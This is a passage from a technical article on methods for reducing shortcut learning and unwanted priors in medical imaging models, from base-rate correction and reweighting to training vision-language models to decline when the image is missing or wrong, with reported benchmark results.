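Even if the increase were certain, nobody could tell which patients the model had harmed. Ten of the 16 would have gone undetected anyway, so the chance that the model was responsible in any one case is 6 in 16, or 38%. A court that asks whether the model more likely than not caused the injury would reject all 16 claims, although the model left six of the patients worse off.

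Better records could help explain why a collapsed lung was missed. If the hospital had kept the image, the exact version of the model and its output, an investigator could add a chest drain to the image and see whether the model now found the collapsed lung. If the hospital had also recorded the doctor's opinion before the model's answer appeared, the investigator could check whether the doctor had changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. Without these records, the investigator couldn't distinguish this kind of error from any other missed diagnosis.

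## Methods for weakening an unwanted prior

The right correction depends on what the developer knows about the artifact. If the only fault is a wrong base rate, one multiplication after training can fix it. If the artifact is a cue in the image, such as a chest drain, the developer usually has to change the training. Many methods for doing so need labels showing which images contain the cue.

### Correcting a wrong base rate

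If a condition is rarer in the training data than among patients, a well-calibrated model gives odds that are too low by a constant factor. Anyone who knows both rates can undo this:

corrected odds = model's odds × (true prior odds / training prior odds)

In the horseshoe kidney example, the model's prior of 1 in 50,000 was about 100 times too low, so the model gave the plain scan odds of about 1 to 5, or a probability of 17%. Multiplying those odds by 100 corrects for this and gives about 20 to 1, or 95%.

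The correction takes almost no effort and discards no evidence, but it assumes that only the class frequencies differ. Both horseshoe and normal kidneys must look the same in the training scans as in the clinic. Jones and Glocker describe other differences, which changing the base rate would not fix. Clinics may refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease, so a model trained where patients arrive late will have seen few early signs. Software may also label radiology reports less accurately in one language than in another.

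Correcting a model's output probabilities does not help if the model gives the evidence too little weight. The method also can't be used on a vision-language model that just writes "two normal kidneys", because there is no probability to correct.

Correcting a model's predictions for a new hospital requires a base rate measured among that hospital's patients. Even with the right rate, the correction cannot remove a shortcut. It multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so a model that wrongly ranks patients with a chest drain above those without one will still do so.

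### Reweighting labelled groups

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 chest X-rays: 450 of sick patients with a tube, 50 of sick patients without one, 50 of healthy patients with a tube and 450 of healthy patients without one. A developer who has labels for the tube can give each image a weight during training:

*w* = P(*y*)P(*s*) / P(*y*, *s*)

Here *y* is the diagnosis and *s* is whether there is a tube. The numerator is the share of images that a given combination of *y* and *s* would have if tubes and illness were unrelated, and the denominator is the share it actually has. The common combinations get a weight of 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.56, and the rare ones get 0.25 / 0.05 = 5. After weighting, each combination counts as 250 images, so the tube no longer predicts the diagnosis.

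Reweighting makes the model less reliable, because 50 images have to count as much as 250. The weighted dataset is equivalent to about 360 equally weighted images, by a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². If the tube matched the diagnosis in 99% of images, the dataset would be equivalent to only about 40. If it always matched, there would be no exceptions to reweight. Reweighting could not have fixed the early COVID-19 datasets, where an image's source always matched its diagnosis.

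A successful correction can also look like a failure. A model that relies only on the tube is right for 90% of these images but wrong for all 100 exceptions. If a model that uses the lungs is right for 80% of every group, its accuracy on an ordinary test is 10 points lower. Whether this matters depends on the use. A doctor can already see the tube, so a model that repeats what the tube suggests adds little. But an automatic system whose future patients follow the same pattern would make more errors after the correction.

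Two other methods also use group labels. Worst-group training minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. Last-layer retraining keeps a trained network's features and retrains only the final layer, which combines them into an answer. The retraining data has equal numbers from each group. This takes little compute, but it works only if the network has already learned to detect the real evidence as well as the cue.

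Yang and colleagues compared these methods on three sets of photographs. In Waterbirds, the background is the cue for the type of bird. In CelebA, a person's gender is the cue for blond hair. UrbanCars has two cues for whether a car is urban or rural: the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, then average accuracy, in percent.

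| Method | Cue labels for training images | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 62.6 / 97.3 | 47.7 / 94.9 | 28.4 / 97.6 |
| Equal-sized groups | All | 86.3 / 93.0 | 85.0 / 92.7 | 73.9 / 92.2 |
| Worst-group training | All | 89.9 / 92.0 | 88.9 / 93.9 | 75.2 / 91.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | Some | 90.4 / 94.1 | 80.1 / 89.7 | 44.5 / 89.7 |
| Just Train Twice | None | 83.1 / 90.6 | 81.5 / 88.1 | 55.8 / 95.9 |
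| SPARE | None | 91.6 / 96.2 | 90.3 / 91.1 | 76.9 / 96.6 |

All the methods greatly improved results for the worst group but lowered the average. This tradeoff is often worthwhile, but a correction can also make everyone worse off. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases in one group and 70% in another, and a correction brings both to 68%. The gap disappears, but more patients in both groups go undiagnosed. Jones and Glocker cite research on this "levelling down" and warn that current fairness methods may cause harm through it. A developer should therefore check each group's accuracy as well as the gap between groups.

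When a disease is rare, sampling equal numbers from each group also makes sick patients as common as healthy ones in the training data, so the model's probabilities need the base-rate correction. The weights in the formula above avoid this because they leave the overall share of sick patients unchanged.

### Finding the groups without labels

The last two methods in the table infer which training images are exceptions. Just Train Twice (Liu et al., 2021) first trains a network briefly. It treats the images this network gets wrong as likely exceptions and repeats them in the training data for a second network.

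Yang and colleagues' method, SPARE, trains a network for an epoch or two (one epoch is one pass through the data), then clusters the images of each class by the network's output. Waterbirds on water, for instance, should already get a more confident "waterbird" prediction than waterbirds on land. Training then continues with images from small clusters sampled more often. Each image in a cluster of *n* gets a sampling probability proportional to (1/*n*)^λ, where λ depends on how clearly the clusters separate.

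Both methods assume that a network learns the cue before the evidence. Theoretical support for this is limited to small networks. Yang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network's early outputs separate typical images from exceptions if there are far more typical images and the cue is strong enough. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory sets a minimum length for the first round of Just Train Twice. A network stopped before it has learned the cue makes errors that may have little to do with the cue.

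Their simulations also lend some support to last-layer retraining. Some neurons learned the real rule while others followed the cue, and retraining could give more weight to those that learned the rule. When the correlation is extreme, however, the last layer has little useful evidence to learn from.

SPARE took about as much computing as ordinary training, while Just Train Twice took five to six times as much. In the comparison, both methods used a smaller validation set with group labels for tuning, so neither avoided group labels completely.

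Reducing a model's reliance on one cue can increase its reliance on another. On UrbanCars, when the first network in Just Train Twice trained for one epoch, the final network lost 8.1 points of accuracy on cars with an unusual background and 13.3 points on cars with an unusual object. With two epochs, the losses were 23.3 and 5.3 points. SPARE lost 5.3 and 3.1 points, and 8.9 points when both cues were unusual. The 8.9-point loss implies a worst-group accuracy of about 88%, but the main comparison gives 76.9%, so the size of SPARE's advantage is uncertain.

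SPARE can also reveal a cue that nobody has already identified. When it clustered a set of ImageNet photographs, the researchers noticed from the clusters that the network associated green leaves with insects and was misclassifying frogs. Resampling raised accuracy on the atypical frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%, while average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.4%.

An image inferred to be an exception may just have the wrong label, and giving it extra weight then teaches the model the error. That risk is serious in medical datasets, where software often extracts the labels from reports. These experiments also used everyday photographs, so they do not show how well the methods work at a new hospital.

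### Discounting a cue in text

Product-of-experts training uses a model that sees only part of the input, such as a hypothesis without its premise, to identify what the main model should not learn. The developer first trains this deliberately biased model, then trains the main model on the combined prediction:

p(answer) ∝ p_main(answer) × p_biased(answer)

Suppose an example contains the word "nobody", and the biased model gives "contradiction" a probability of 90% and the two other answers 5% each. The main model learns little from the example if "contradiction" is correct, because the combined prediction is already good, but it learns a lot if another answer is correct, because the combined prediction is poor. After training, the developer discards the biased model.

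In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) tested a simpler version on SNLI. It weights each example by roughly 1 / confidence^1.5, where confidence is the highest probability the biased model assigns to any answer. Accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while the main model's agreement with the biased model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. Training time was about the same.

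This fall in agreement with the biased model is weak evidence that the main model relied less on artifacts. A perfect model would agree with the biased one exactly as often as the biased one is right, for which Mathew gives two figures, 45.8% and 57.7%. If the second figure is correct, even the original model agreed less often than a perfect one would, so a further fall is not clearly an improvement. The simplified weighting also reduces the weight of examples on which the biased model is confident but wrong, although these are the best examples for unlearning the artifact.

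Any method of this kind can also discard useful information, because some clues, such as negation, are partly legitimate evidence.

### Separating the cue from the evidence

Feature disentanglement divides a network's internal features into two sets. One set, *z*₁, has to predict the disease, and the other, *z*₂, has to predict the cue. A penalty discourages the two from sharing information:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × dependence(*z*₁, *z*₂)

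A larger λ enforces a stricter separation. Developers can measure dependence with several measures, including mutual information and distance correlation, which is zero only if the two sets of features are independent. Adversarial training, a related method, uses a single set of features and penalises the network when a second classifier can recover the cue from them.

Müller and Berens compared such methods on chest X-rays and retinal scans. In 95% of the X-rays used for training, the patient's sex corresponded to whether they had fluid around the lungs. In the retinal scans, the cue was planted by filtering out a narrow band of spatial frequencies. For the reversed tests, they chose images so that the cue pointed to the wrong diagnosis 95% of the time. Rebalancing here means repeating images from the rare groups until all groups are similar in size.

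| Method | AUC, chest, original test | AUC, chest, reversed | AUC, retina, reversed | Sex recovered from disease features | Training time, chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 min |
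| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 min |

On the chest X-rays, simple rebalancing did about as well as the best of the more elaborate methods, although the network's disease features still predicted the patient's sex well above the 50% expected from guessing. On the retinal scans, adding a distance correlation penalty to rebalancing improved results further. Using maximum mean discrepancy as the measure of dependence lowered the AUC on the original chest test to 0.74, so a poorly chosen penalty can do more harm than the cue it is meant to suppress.

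The benefits were generally small when the cue was only moderately reliable in training. The reversed tests are also an extreme case, since few hospitals would have the opposite correlation. The methods had labels for the one cue they were meant to remove, and all the test images came from the same sources as the training images, so the benchmark does not show what would happen at another hospital.

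Earlier benchmarks of methods that hide group membership found no consistent improvement over ordinary training. Jones and Glocker explain this with a proof that hiding a trait removes useful information when future patients resemble those in the training data. The methods can still help if the trait is linked to the disease in the training data but not where the model will be used.

### Learning from a clean teacher

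A small set of clean images can sometimes replace labels for the cue. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained a teacher network on 20% of the data, chosen to be free of a planted cue, and a student network on the rest, where the cue correlated with the diagnosis. Small classifiers attached to the intermediate layers of both networks predicted the diagnosis, and the student's loss penalized differences from the teacher at each of these layers and in the final answer.

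In one test, a small square in chest X-rays matched the diagnosis of collapsed lung 95% of the time. The researchers compared sensitivity between patients for whom the square indicated the right diagnosis and those for whom it indicated the wrong one. The gap was 91 percentage points after ordinary training, 98 after worst-group training, 95 after Just Train Twice and 9 with the teacher. When the cue was noise spread across the image, the teacher reduced the gap only from 94 points to 37.

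Guidance at the intermediate layers was essential. With a square that always matched the diagnosis, the gap was 8 points when the student was trained to match the teacher at several layers, but 66 points when it was trained to match only the teacher's final answers.

The method also did well on X-rays from another institution. A student trained with the perfectly correlated square reached an AUC of 0.76 there, compared with 0.55 for ordinary training on the same corrupted images and 0.74 for a network trained without any planted cue. The other medical experiments in this section provide weaker evidence of success at a new site.

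However, "clean" meant only that an image lacked the planted square or noise. The X-rays came from CheXpert and may still have shown chest drains. If the teacher relied on these, it could have passed that shortcut to the student, and the second hospital's images might not have revealed it. Selecting truly clean images requires someone to recognise the artifact, which is hardest when people cannot see it. The method's advantage over the others may also have come partly from access to the clean images rather than from the use of a teacher.

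### Teaching a model to decline

A vision-language model that answers without the right image needs training examples in which the correct response is to decline, because there is no cue to remove. Ahmed and colleagues provide these examples with TIDE, a two-stage training method.

The first stage trains the projector, the part of the model that converts image features into a form the language model can use. For each question, the projector has to give the correct image a higher score than four wrong candidates:

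loss = −log [exp(*s*₀ / 0.2) / Σ exp(*s*ₖ / 0.2)]

Here *s*₀ measures how well the correct image matches the question, and the sum covers all five candidates. If the scores did not depend on the images, all five would be equal and the loss would be log 5, or about 1.61. Scoring the correct image higher than the others lowers the loss.

The second stage pairs each question with four images: its own, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind, and an unrelated one. The target is the normal answer for the first and a refusal for the other three. The researchers used 3,000 questions, which gave 12,000 examples, and trained only a small set of added weights in the language model.

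Tests of the method covered ten base models, some trained more than once with different random seeds, for 15 versions in total. Given a blank or wrong image, the models answered as if it supported the question 45.0% to 88.2% of the time before training and 2.9% to 18.1% of the time afterwards.

Wrong images of the same kind, such as a misfiled chest X-ray, remained the hardest case. Averaged over four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% for blank images and from 23.7% to 3.5% for unrelated ones, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% for wrong images of the same kind.

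The second stage accounts for most of the improvement. The first stage alone raised Qwen's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. The proof that a contrast between images rules out models that ignore them also applies to a different formula from the one the researchers used, and training on that formula left the rate near its original level. In the second stage, the wrong images mattered more than practice in refusing. Training on unanswerable questions about valid images left the rate at 77.3%, while randomly chosen wrong images worked as well as carefully selected ones.

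The main drawback is that the model also declines when it has the right image. Across the four Qwen seeds, it declined 3.5% to 25.0% of valid images, with an average of 14.8%, compared with 2.6% before training. One version of another model, InternVL3-8B, declined 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

How much this matters depends on how often images are missing. Suppose an app receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 have blank or wrong images in the same mix as the test. At Qwen's average rates, TIDE would prevent about 36 mirages but refuse about 1,200 more valid images. That could be worthwhile if users simply upload another image after a refusal and a mirage could mean a missed melanoma, but not if users give up. Developers can adjust the balance after training. For one seed, an adjustment reduced refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% of valid images, with a mirage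 rate of 10.3%.

Separate software that checks whether an image matches the question can prevent about as many mirages in Qwen as TIDE does, but it cannot improve the answers. At similar mirage rates, TIDE answered 45.4% of questions with valid images correctly, compared with 38.4% for one such checker. When told to decline if necessary, the untrained model refused to answer 38.0% of questions with valid images.

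The improvement also carried over to unfamiliar data. When the researchers left one of the ten kinds of data out of the second stage and then tested on it, the average mirage rate was 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for models trained on all ten. On a separate test set, MMStar, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with no loss of accuracy. These tests did not include real upload errors from a hospital.

TIDE does not stop a prior from overriding a valid image. Accuracy on HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on what a picture shows, rose only from 56.2% to 56.7%. Warnings in the prompt and changes to attention have so far helped only a little with this problem.

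### Collecting different data

All the methods that change training either reuse the exceptions already in the dataset or require clean or altered examples. New data can add more exceptions. In the tube example, adding 400 sick patients without a tube and 400 healthy patients with one would give 1,800 images in which the tube doesn't predict whether a patient is sick. All 1,800 would count equally, whereas reweighting made the original 1,000 equivalent to about 360 equally weighted images.

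This requires a lot of data when the exceptions are rare. Finding 400 horseshoe kidneys at a rate of 1 in 500 would take about 200,000 scans. A specialist archive could supply them sooner, but its images might share a scanner or a style, which would create a new artifact.

Müller and Berens note that in DeGrave's COVID-19 research, a smaller dataset chosen to avoid correlations between source and diagnosis gave better results at other hospitals than a larger one. The most useful new images are therefore those that break the link between the cue and the diagnosis, such as scans of sick and healthy patients taken on the same machines during the same months.

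New data may not be enough if the model cannot use the evidence in it. The clock generator trained on nearly every position of the hands still failed when it received the time as text. Giving the model a reference drawing can often avoid this problem.

Developers need to test whichever method they choose at a hospital that contributed no training data. Such tests remain uncommon even in research that compares methods. Of the 322 formally published comparative studies that Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed, only 30.1% included a qualifying test on outside data. The outside hospital's data should also differ from the training data in the suspected cue. If a model may be using chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, for example, the test needs images of untreated collapsed lungs.
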